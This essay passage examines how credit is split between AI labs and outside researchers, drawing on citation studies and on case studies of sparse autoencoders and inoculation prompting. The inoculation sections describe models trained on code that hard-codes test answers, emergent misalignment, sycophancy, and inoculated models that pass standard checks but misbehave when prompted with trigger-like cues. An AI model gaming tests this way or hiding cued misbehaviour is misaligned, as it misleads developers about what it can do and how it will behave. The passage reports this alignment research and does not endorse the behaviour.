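Some of his other comparisons were looser. He likened the search for a network's internal algorithms to program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program from a description of what it should do. He also called detecting deceptive models almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model.

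Commenters disagreed about how justified the charge was. One thought it might be worth telling researchers to read about program synthesis, but considered "reinventing" far too strong a word for their work. Another objected that a trojan makes a model behave very differently when the trigger appears, whereas deception may not change behaviour so clearly. A third defended reinvention as valuable in itself. Others agreed with Casper, and one added that the developers of causal scrubbing, a way of testing explanations of a network, didn't seem to engage closely with related work by Geiger and colleagues.

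The objection to "reinventing" is convincing for program synthesis, because two fields can face similar difficulties without repeating each other's results. It is less convincing for superposition, where earlier researchers had already published the general problem and some of the vocabulary. *Toy Models of Superposition* did show when superposition appears in small networks, but a paper with new results can still need to cite earlier work that used other terms.

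New names also make older work harder to find. Someone who searches for "superposition" may never see a paper on "entanglement", so one group's choice of words can leave later researchers unaware of a whole literature.

### When a company and a university make the same discovery

Complaints like these can't show whether a company's name attracts credit, because company and university papers usually report different things. Bikard (2018), in *Made in Academia*, avoided this problem by studying 39 discoveries that at least one academic team and one company team published at about the same time. He then checked which of the 90 papers on these discoveries inventors cited in 479 later patents. The matching papers came out 2.2 months apart on average, and in 24 of the 39 cases they appeared back to back.

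One of the discoveries was a mutation that makes diabetic mice obese. Millennium Pharmaceuticals and Rockefeller University each published a paper on it. When a San Diego company called X-Ceptor patented a method for treating obesity and other diseases, it cited Millennium's paper but not Rockefeller's.

Overall, patents were 23% less likely to cite the academic paper than the company one. In 43% of cases, the patent cited both papers. In the other 57%, it was twice as likely to cite the company paper, so about 38% of all cases cited only the company paper and 19% only the academic one. In total, about 81% cited the company paper and 62% cited the academic one, which is about 23% lower.

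The gap remained when Bikard excluded inventors who had ever coauthored a paper with any of the scientists involved. It also appeared when the academic team came from a top university, and even when the inventors were academics themselves. In interviews, inventors said they trusted academic results less because these often failed when a company tried to repeat them.

There are several reasons not to apply the 23% figure to alignment:

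- Patents have different citation rules from research papers. An inventor doesn't have to cite a second paper that reports the same finding, and those Bikard interviewed said they cited whichever came to mind first.
- Most of the discoveries were in the life sciences, where inventors regard company results as more reliable. In alignment, outsiders often can't repeat a lab's experiment because they have no access to the model.
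- Scientists might favour academic papers just as inventors favour company ones. Bikard thought this plausible but couldn't test it with patents.
- Because Bikard finds simultaneous discoveries through joint citations, his sample leaves out cases in which scientists had already forgotten one of the teams.

### What the second team gets

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured what scientists lose by publishing second. They used the structural biologists' databank, where deposits stay secret until publication, and found 1,611 races in which the second team deposited its structure before the first team's became public. The second team in each race had therefore finished independently.

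The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning papers, leaving them with 44% of each pair's total. The 822 biologists Hill and Stein surveyed expected losing papers to receive 59% fewer citations on average.

Most of the citation penalty came from where the papers appeared. Losing papers were nearly 20% less likely to get into a top-ten journal, and among papers in the same journal the citation gap was only 4%. The penalty also depended on the delay between papers. Losing papers released within a month of the winner had no penalty, while those released about eight months after it had a penalty of 50%.

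Hill and Stein also divided teams into better-known and lesser-known halves, using the number of citations their background and record would predict.

| Race | Winner's share of citations | Loser's share |
|---|---|---|
| All races | 56% | 44% |
| Better-known team beats lesser-known team | 65% | 35% |
| Lesser-known team beats better-known team | 46% | 54% |

A better-known team got more than half the citations even when it finished second. If the effects of order and reputation add together, finishing first raised a team's share by 5.5 percentage points from an even split, and being better known raised it by 9.5. That gives 50 + 5.5 + 9.5 = 65 percent for a better-known team that finished first and 50 + 5.5 − 9.5 = 46 percent for a lesser-known one. Reputation therefore seems to have mattered more than order, though better-known teams may also have written better papers.

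These figures don't transfer easily to alignment either. A protein has one correct structure, so a second paper mostly confirms the first, but the two SAE papers contained different experiments, and DPO and SLiC-HF had different loss functions. Journal placement, which caused most of the penalty in biology, matters less in a field where people read preprints and lab websites.

Structural biologists are also unusually secretive. In the survey, 80% said they rarely or never circulated a preprint before publication. An alignment team is more likely to see a rival's preprint in time to change its own paper. Hill and Stein studied biologists in a similar position, who had collected their data but not finished their structure when a rival's came out. These biologists took 1.4 years longer than teams that had already finished, and tended to add more structures and write more about what the protein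 does. The citation gap in those races was 28%.

The lack of a penalty for very close releases may be more relevant. If alignment researchers treat such gaps as biologists do, the two weeks or less between SLiC-HF and DPO would have barely affected which paper people cited.

### Company papers in machine learning

Studies of machine learning cover many more papers, but they compare papers on different subjects. They consistently find that company papers receive more citations. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), papers involving a company had about twice as many citations as other AI papers, and they still had more after controlling for topic, year and number of institutions. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) starts from about 230,000 papers and reports that company papers published after 2012 averaged 83.6 citations, almost five times the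 academic average.

Average citation counts can be misleading, because most papers in every group have few citations or none and a few have a great many. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021) gives averages of 23 citations for industry papers and 10 for academic ones. Of the ten most cited papers, five had only academic authors and two had only industry authors. Two of ten is still a high share for industry, which wrote 4% of the papers.

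Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. For 2018 to 2022, the median was 86 citations for papers with company funding, 44 for those with public or nonprofit funding, and 10 for those with no recorded funding. Because these are medians, a few famous papers have little effect on them. But the study classified each paper by the funders it acknowledged. A university paper that acknowledges a Google grant therefore counts as company-funded, while a paper by Google's own staff may count as unfunded if it lists no funder.

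They also describe 12% of company-funded papers as highly cited, compared with 4% of publicly or nonprofit-funded ones. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each. It was 570 for company-funded papers and 893 for publicly or nonprofit-funded ones, so the second group's papers needed more citations to count as highly cited, which exaggerates the companies' lead.

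Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than average, but papers in the other two groups cited their own group at rates even further above average. Gnewuch and colleagues call company-funded research insular, but these figures are weak evidence that company-funded researchers are unusually likely to overlook other people's work. Company-funded papers cited slightly newer work, with an average age of 4.79 years, against 5.03 for unfunded research. In all three groups, citations peaked for papers about two years old, so a recent version of an idea may gain citations at the expense of its precursor.

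In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies with six American universities, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 concerned safety and reliability. They divided each paper's citations among institutions in proportion to the number of authors from each. Company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the universities. After adjustment for topic, a company paper's odds of being in the most-cited 1% were 4.5 times those of a university paper.

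None of this shows that a company's name causes people to cite its papers. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) raises the alternative that companies hire academics whose work already attracts attention. Companies also release software, datasets and models, and researchers who use these cite the accompanying papers. Strauss and colleagues' comparison leaves out the nonprofit staff, fellows and independent researchers who did much of the outside work on SAEs and steering, unless they co-wrote a paper with someone at one of the eleven institutions.

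### Early preprints and attention

A team can also gain citations by releasing its work sooner. *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (Feldman, Lo and Ammar, 2018) describes a hypothetical case in which two researchers independently develop the same method. One posts a preprint immediately, and the other waits until a conference accepts the paper. Readers may give most of the credit to the researcher who posted first, even though both papers appear at the same conference.

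Feldman and colleagues tested this worry by analysing 4,392 papers from leading computer science conferences between 2007 and 2016. Papers posted on arXiv before acceptance received 65% more citations in the following year than those posted afterwards. The researchers controlled for the conference, each paper's time on arXiv and the record of its most influential author, but not for the paper's quality or the authors' institutions. Because researchers may post their best work sooner, Feldman and colleagues don't claim that early posting caused the difference.

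Physics provides stronger evidence that attention alone can increase citations. arXiv announces each day's papers in order of submission, and some authors time their submissions to appear at the top. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) separated these authors from those who seemed to have reached the top by accident. Astrophysics papers in first place had a median citation count 83% higher than papers further down. For papers seemingly there by accident, the advantage was still 44%. If machine learning works the same way, a lab that can announce a paper to a large audience will collect more citations than unknown authors with an equally good preprint.

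Early posting might also help well-known authors by revealing their names to referees. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) found that ICLR 2020 papers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell were significantly more likely to be accepted if they were visible on arXiv during review. Papers from other universities showed no significant benefit. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), using ICLR data from 2018 to 2022, found that early posting had at most a small effect on acceptance, and that the effect did not differ significantly by the authors' citation counts or their institution's rank. They used a paper's citations to correct for its quality, which could bias the estimate if early posting itself increases citations.

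### How records distort the counts

Citation counts depend on databases that match each reference to a paper, and alignment papers are often hard to match. ML Anthology, an online index, lists the conference version of the SAE paper by Cunningham and colleagues as "Huben et al." and gives authors a reference in that form to copy. Lab papers that exist only as web pages cause even more confusion. The table compares three entries in two reference lists.

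| Work | In Saphra and Wiegreffe | In Madsen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outside team's SAE paper | Cunningham et al., 2024 | Huben et al., 2024 |
| Anthropic's 2023 SAE paper | Bricken et al., 2023, described as a blog post | Bricken et al., 2023a and 2023b, with volume, issue and page numbers |
| Anthropic's 2024 SAE paper | Templeton et al., 2024 | Templeton, 2024 |

Madsen and colleagues list Anthropic's 2023 paper twice with identical details, including volume and issue numbers that make a website look like a journal. At least three other works also appear twice in the same list, so the duplication isn't limited to lab websites. In the last row, a paper by a large team appears to have a single author.

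Citation counts also don't reflect where in a paper the citations appear. In their introduction, Madsen and colleagues cite only Anthropic's 2023 paper for SAEs. In their related work section, they cite the outside team and OpenAI instead. These citations would count equally in a database, though more people probably read the introduction.

Some papers are missing from a database altogether. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large free database, and had to collect them from the company's website.

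The data from Strauss and colleagues also seem to lack OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a model trained from human feedback to follow instructions. That paper had about 13,000 citations, and including it would raise their OpenAI total of 17,709 by about 73%.

Most of these problems would affect a comparison of citation counts for the two 2023 SAE papers. References to the outside team's paper vary in first author and year, and references to Anthropic's web page take several forms. Many databases don't index forum posts, so they would also leave out the interim report that both teams followed.

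Even an accurate count would measure only how often people cite each paper, not who they think had the idea first. Some authors cite Anthropic's paper for its method of resetting dead features, and others may cite the outside team's paper for its results on models with several layers. To find out whom researchers credit with the idea, someone would have to read the sentences that cite the two papers.

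## When the two sides are not separate

Comparing labs with outside researchers by dates or citations requires assigning every paper to one side, and some papers don't fit on either. In October 2025, two groups released papers on inoculation prompting, a way to stop a model from learning unwanted behavior during training. One group came from universities, a nonprofit and a government institute. The other consisted of two Anthropic employees, two people on a fellowship that Anthropic runs, and seven people from elsewhere. The groups found out about each other before publishing and agreed on a name for the method and a release date.

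### How inoculation prompting works

Developers fine-tune a model on examples of the behaviour they want, but these examples often also contain behaviour they don't want. Inoculation prompting keeps the answers in the examples but changes each prompt to ask for the unwanted behaviour. Developers then leave out that request when they use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on coding problems whose solutions cheat. One problem asks for a function that finds a number's smallest prime divisor and gives a single test, in which the answer for 10 should be 2. The solution in the training data returns 2 for every number. A model trained on such examples also cheats on new problems. When asked for a function that returns the first element of each sublist, with a test whose answer is [1, 3], it writes one that always returns [1, 3]. The inoculated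 data keeps the same cheating solution, but the prompt adds that the code should work only on the provided test and fail on all other inputs. A model trained on this version, and then asked without the extra instruction, writes code that correctly takes the first element of each sublist.

Both groups think the method works because the instruction makes the bad answer less surprising to the model. Fine-tuning raises the probability p of the recorded answer by lowering the loss −log p. If there are only two possible answers, cheating and honest, the push towards cheating is 1 − p. Suppose the model would cheat with probability 0.05 under the ordinary prompt and 0.90 under the inoculation prompt. Training then starts with a loss of 3.00 and a push of 0.95 on the ordinary prompt, compared with a loss of 0.11 and a push of 0.10 on the inoculation prompt. Because the model already cheats when asked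 to, training on the inoculation prompt puts little pressure on it to cheat in general.

If this is right, prompts that bring out more bad behaviour before training should inoculate better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between the two of 0.57 for cheating on code, 0.57 for agreeing with a user's wrong answers in maths, 0.69 for abusive replies on Reddit and 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In a fifth case, none of their prompts made the base version of Qwen 2, an Alibaba model, cheat before training, yet the prompts still inoculated it. This doesn't fit the simple account above, in which an instruction that has no effect before training should not inoculate the model.

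Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), whose paper has the same main title, tested the explanation in other ways. A placebo prompt worded much like a working one, but with no mention of the bad behaviour, gave no protection. After they taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against learning Spanish. A matching experiment with Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well.

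| | Tan and colleagues | Wichers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliations | University College London, Center on Long-Term Risk, McGill, UK AI Security Institute | Anthropic Fellows, MATS, Constellation, Redwood Research, Anthropic |
| Models trained | OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | Alibaba's Qwen 2, Mistral's Mixtral, Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma |
| Place of the instruction | System prompt, which comes before the user's message | User's message |
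| Unwanted behaviour | Spanish or capitals, emergent misalignment, hidden triggers, traits passed on through unrelated data | Cheating on tests, a false cue in reviews, sycophancy, toxicity |
| Main emphasis | Choosing which of several traits a model learns | Keeping the useful skill while blocking the bad habit |

In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English and still often used capitals. When they included a prompt about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

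They then studied emergent misalignment, the general malice that can follow training on insecure code. One prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced it for three datasets, including one that contained nothing evil, only odd tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour they were trained on.

Wichers and colleagues paid more attention to the method's drawbacks. When all the training solutions were cheats, Qwen 2 wrote more correct programs after training with two of their four inoculation prompts than it had before training. But small changes in wording had large effects. In the maths setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, while the same sentence beginning with "Respond" worked much less well. Inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave when asked.

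### Separate papers, released together

According to a footnote in *Inoculation prompting*, the forum post that announced both papers, by the time each group learned that the other was studying the same technique, merging the projects no longer made sense. They decided to coordinate the name and the release instead. Tan's group had proposed the name, and Wichers and colleagues credit Daniel Tan with it in their acknowledgments. Tan's group thanks Samuel Marks, an Anthropic employee and last author on Wichers and colleagues' paper, for feedback.

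According to the announcement, both papers came out that day, and other forum users were linking to the announcement by 9 October. The groups chose the release dates together, so those dates are no evidence about who was first. The footnote is more informative, but it relies on the groups' own account and doesn't give either project's start date.

Wichers and colleagues published a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog on 16 October, at least a week after the preprint, so anyone who relied on the blog would date the Anthropic paper too late. For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the arXiv date was the misleading one.

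Both groups had earlier work to draw on. The February 2025 paper on emergent misalignment included a version of the insecure-code data in which users asked for the flawed code for teaching purposes, and the model trained on it did not become broadly misaligned. This was essentially inoculation, except that the requests varied and the researchers used them as a comparison rather than a remedy. Tan and Niels Warncke, another of Tan's coauthors, had also worked on that paper, and the other group cites it. In the grades used for the SAE papers, this is a shared published source followed by informal contact. The persona vectors paper from that summer also used a similar idea, with a steering vector in place of the prompt.

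A third paper, by Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, appeared in the same month. They extended the idea to reinforcement learning by using one prompt when the model produced its answers and another when training on those answers. Both other papers describe this work as concurrent, but Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Nevan Wichers co-wrote both this paper and the Wichers paper. Under ICML's rules, that overlap would be enough to stop reviewers from presuming that those two papers were independent.

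One clear benefit of releasing the papers together was that both groups answered questions in the same comment thread, where they discovered a disagreement. Tan's group had trained on a dataset in which half the examples were bad, and found that a general instruction to be malicious barely helped. The instruction had to mention that the bad behaviour depended on an unusual token. Wichers's group had also used a half-and-half mixture, but put the same instruction on every example and found that it worked well. The groups agreed that the conflict deserved further experiments. Another reader suspected that inoculating harmless data would teach a model to ignore instructions. Wichers tested this and found that it did for the Reddit data but not for the coding data. The 27 October version of the preprint includes the result.

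### Criticism from the same people

The most thorough criticism so far came from outside the labs, partly from people who had helped create the method. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculated models passed the usual tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled those used in training. The inoculation prompt itself triggered the misbehavior, as did harmless prompts of a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. Models trained on requests for insecure code for teaching purposes had the same problem, so the precursor's reassuring result no longer stands as first reported. Tan is an author of the new paper, and four of its five authors had worked on the precursor.

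The method still has some use. A model that misbehaves only after certain cues does so less often than one that misbehaves everywhere, and Dubiński and colleagues found less of this cued misbehaviour when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples with written-out reasoning. But a developer who ran only standard tests would have too much confidence in the model.

Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke, who co-wrote the Tan paper with others, raised a related doubt in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, which repeated experiments from both papers in seven settings. Any fixed phrase in the training prompts can tie what the model learns to that phrase, so removing it at test time weakens wanted and unwanted traits alike. Some of the apparent inoculation comes from this change of prompt. When the researchers reworded the inoculation prompt many times, the wanted trait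 often came back, but the unwanted one usually did too.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, presented at ICML in 2026, contains evidence that the change of prompt between training and testing can't fully explain the effect. In three models with 6.9 billion parameters, a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Prompts that asked for the bad trait reduced it more than placebo prompts did, and some protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time.

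The maths result has fared worse. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, also at ICML in 2026, rebuilt the benchmark to block shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's mistake. A model can stop agreeing with a wrong answer without giving the right one. Tan's group has also become more cautious about its own claim. The subtitle of *Inoculation Prompting* changed from "can suppress them" in the preprint to "can reduce trait expression" at ICLR 2026.

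*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests adding the inoculation instruction to only part of the data, which requires sorting good examples from bad. Bad examples that were missed and kept ordinary prompts made the unwanted trait leak at every error rate tested. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) teaches the model an invented "quarantine" token for use in inoculation prompts. The trigger problem remained, as mentioning quarantine at test time raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51 on questions like those in training and from 0.17 to 0.37 on others.

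Both October papers dealt only with fine-tuning on fixed examples. The main source on the use of inoculation in a commercial model is a November 2025 paper by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Dubiński and colleagues cite it to show that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production, in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They couldn't examine that training, so they tested the nearest available equivalents.

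Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who co-wrote the Wichers paper, notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general instructions worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, whereas his own group had needed specific ones. He suspects the difference depends on whether the model trains on its own behaviour or on answers from elsewhere. If so, Anthropic's success doesn't simply repeat the October results, and outsiders who fine-tune on fixed examples can't expect a general prompt to work as well.

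### Two posts that became one paper

Two groups handled an overlap differently ten months earlier, in December 2024. Nabeshima's *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced a new kind of SAE on LessWrong. A commenter congratulated Nabeshima, mentioned having very similar work due out the following week, and offered to collaborate or at least avoid duplication. Nabeshima suggested a call. About a week after the first post, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda published their version, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* (2024), and wrote that they had worked "independently and in parallel" and had picked the same name.

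Both versions deal with a fault called absorption. An SAE may have one feature for female names and another for "Lily". Since every Lily is female, the sparsity penalty rewards it for using the Lily feature alone, and the general feature stops responding to that name. A Matryoshka SAE prevents this by making the first part of its dictionary do the job without the rest. If ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features, training lowers

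‖h − ĥₘ‖², added up over several values of m.

The early features can't rely on a later Lily feature, so they have to cover Lily themselves.

The link between the two teams is again best described as a shared published source, which makes their matching name less surprising. Both cite *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, a 2022 paper that nests representations in the same way and takes its name from the Russian dolls. Bussmann's team also thanks Tom White for first suggesting that they apply it to SAEs. The two posts thank entirely different people, which fits the claim of independence but can't prove it.

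Nabeshima drew ten dictionary sizes at random for each batch of data and studied a tiny model trained on children's stories. Bussmann's team fixed five sizes in advance and used Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. By March 2025 they had combined the work in one preprint, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at ICML that year. They compared the two designs, and fixed sizes did slightly better on Gemma. In one test, absorption fell to 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an otherwise similar SAE, but training took about 50% longer and reconstruction was slightly less accurate.

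A merger settles credit by agreement but hides some of what happened. Bussmann and Nabeshima are joint first authors, and a coin flip decided the order. The usual citation is now "Bussmann et al.", although Nabeshima posted first. Patrick Leask, who co-wrote the second post, appears only in the merged paper's acknowledgments, while Adam Karvonen, whom that post had thanked, became an author. Bikard's search requires two papers with no shared authors, so it would miss this discovery.

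The inoculation groups kept their papers separate, which preserved a record of two efforts. But the two preprints came out in the same month and share a main title, so it is easy to cite one for the other's results. A merged paper with a direct comparison is more convenient for people who want to use the method, while separate papers are better evidence of how often ideas arise twice.

### Fellows, mentors and people who move

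Hoagy Cunningham was first author of the outside team's SAE preprint of September 2023. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024, lists him as a coauthor and gives Anthropic as every author's affiliation, so he moved within eight months. Anyone who checked only current employers would find an Anthropic researcher listed first on the best-known outside paper on SAEs. Using employers at the time of the work avoids this mistake and is the only sensible rule for people who move, but it can't separate what Cunningham learned outside from what Anthropic gained by hiring him.

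Fellows are harder to classify because they hold two positions at once. The Wichers paper had two Anthropic Fellows as its lead authors. The company's blog describes the research as part of its fellows programme, but the paper lists the fellows separately from Anthropic's staff, and both gave Gmail addresses. Dividing credit by author, as Strauss and colleagues did, would give Anthropic 2/11 (18%) of the credit for the paper if only employees count, and 4/11 (36%) if fellows count too.

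Lab researchers also mentor work done outside the labs. Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, supervised Bussmann and Leask through MATS, and a grant from the nonprofit AI Safety Support paid for their time. Nanda helped decide how to build the method and design the experiments. MATS lists the merged paper as research by its alumni. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, includes the paper by Tan and colleagues among its own research because one of the seven authors works there. If each organisation counted the publications on its own website, some papers would be counted more than once.

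### Four papers under different rules

There are several reasonable ways to decide whether a paper came from a lab. The table applies them to four papers in this section, using each author's employer at the time.

| Paper | Lab employees among the authors | Funding | Models studied | Did a lab have to run the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | All | Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet | Yes |
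| Wichers and colleagues, 2025 | 2 of 11 | Anthropic's fellows programme, at least in part | Downloadable models from four companies | No |
| Tan and colleagues, 2025 | None | Open Philanthropy, Foresight, Cooperative AI Foundation | GPT-4.1 and downloadable Qwen models | Yes, for GPT-4.1 |
| Bussmann and colleagues, 2025 | Nanda | Lightspeed Grants, AI Safety Support | Google's downloadable Gemma 2 and a small model by Nabeshima | No |

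If a lab paper needs only one author employed by a lab, three of the four qualify. If most of its authors must be lab employees, only the paper by Templeton and colleagues does. If a lab must have funded the work, that paper and the one by Wichers and colleagues qualify. If a lab must have made the main models, all four do. The share of lab papers therefore ranges from a quarter to all of them, depending only on the definition.

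Two rules can also select the same number of papers but not the same ones. Two papers depended on a model that only a lab could run, and two had lab funding. The first pair includes Tan's paper, which had no lab employees or lab funding but needed OpenAI's fine-tuning service for its main experiments. Wichers's paper is only in the second pair, because it came from Anthropic's fellowship and trained models that anyone can download.

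Only *Scaling Monosemanticity* falls on the same side under every rule. A study that used only papers like that one to compare labs with universities would get a clear answer, but it would leave out much of the work in which alignment researchers overlap.

### Money, access and freedom to publish

The distinction between labs and academia can still be useful even if some cases are borderline. Labs have more money than academic researchers and better access to their own models, and they can stop their staff from publishing. Those differences affect who can make a discovery and who gets to announce it.

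All of this is true, and the papers above contain good examples. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had 33,554,432 features, 512 times as many as the 65,536 in the main dictionary of the merged Matryoshka paper. Nobody outside Anthropic could have repeated the experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet. Outside researchers found the trigger problem in inoculation prompting with small-scale fine-tuning, but only Anthropic can check how serious it is in Claude's training.

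But money, access and freedom to publish are three different things, and a single label doesn't show which of them a paper had. For company control over publication, the question is whether any author needed an employer's permission. This question applies to the Wichers paper, since one employee among eleven authors could be enough, but not to Tan's. For access, the question is whether outsiders can repeat the experiments. The Wichers paper is better in this respect because its models are public, while the GPT-4.1 experiments can be repeated only as long as OpenAI offers the model for fine-tuning. Tan's group reduced this problem by reproducing several results on Qwen.

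Questions of priority are better answered by looking at individual contributors than at either side as a whole. Wichers and colleagues list who did what: the two fellows ran the main experiments and developed the theory, three MATS scholars built the first proof of concept, and the Anthropic employees advised. That list is a better guide to credit for the paper than the company's name at the top of the blog, though it doesn't include who first thought of asking a model to misbehave.
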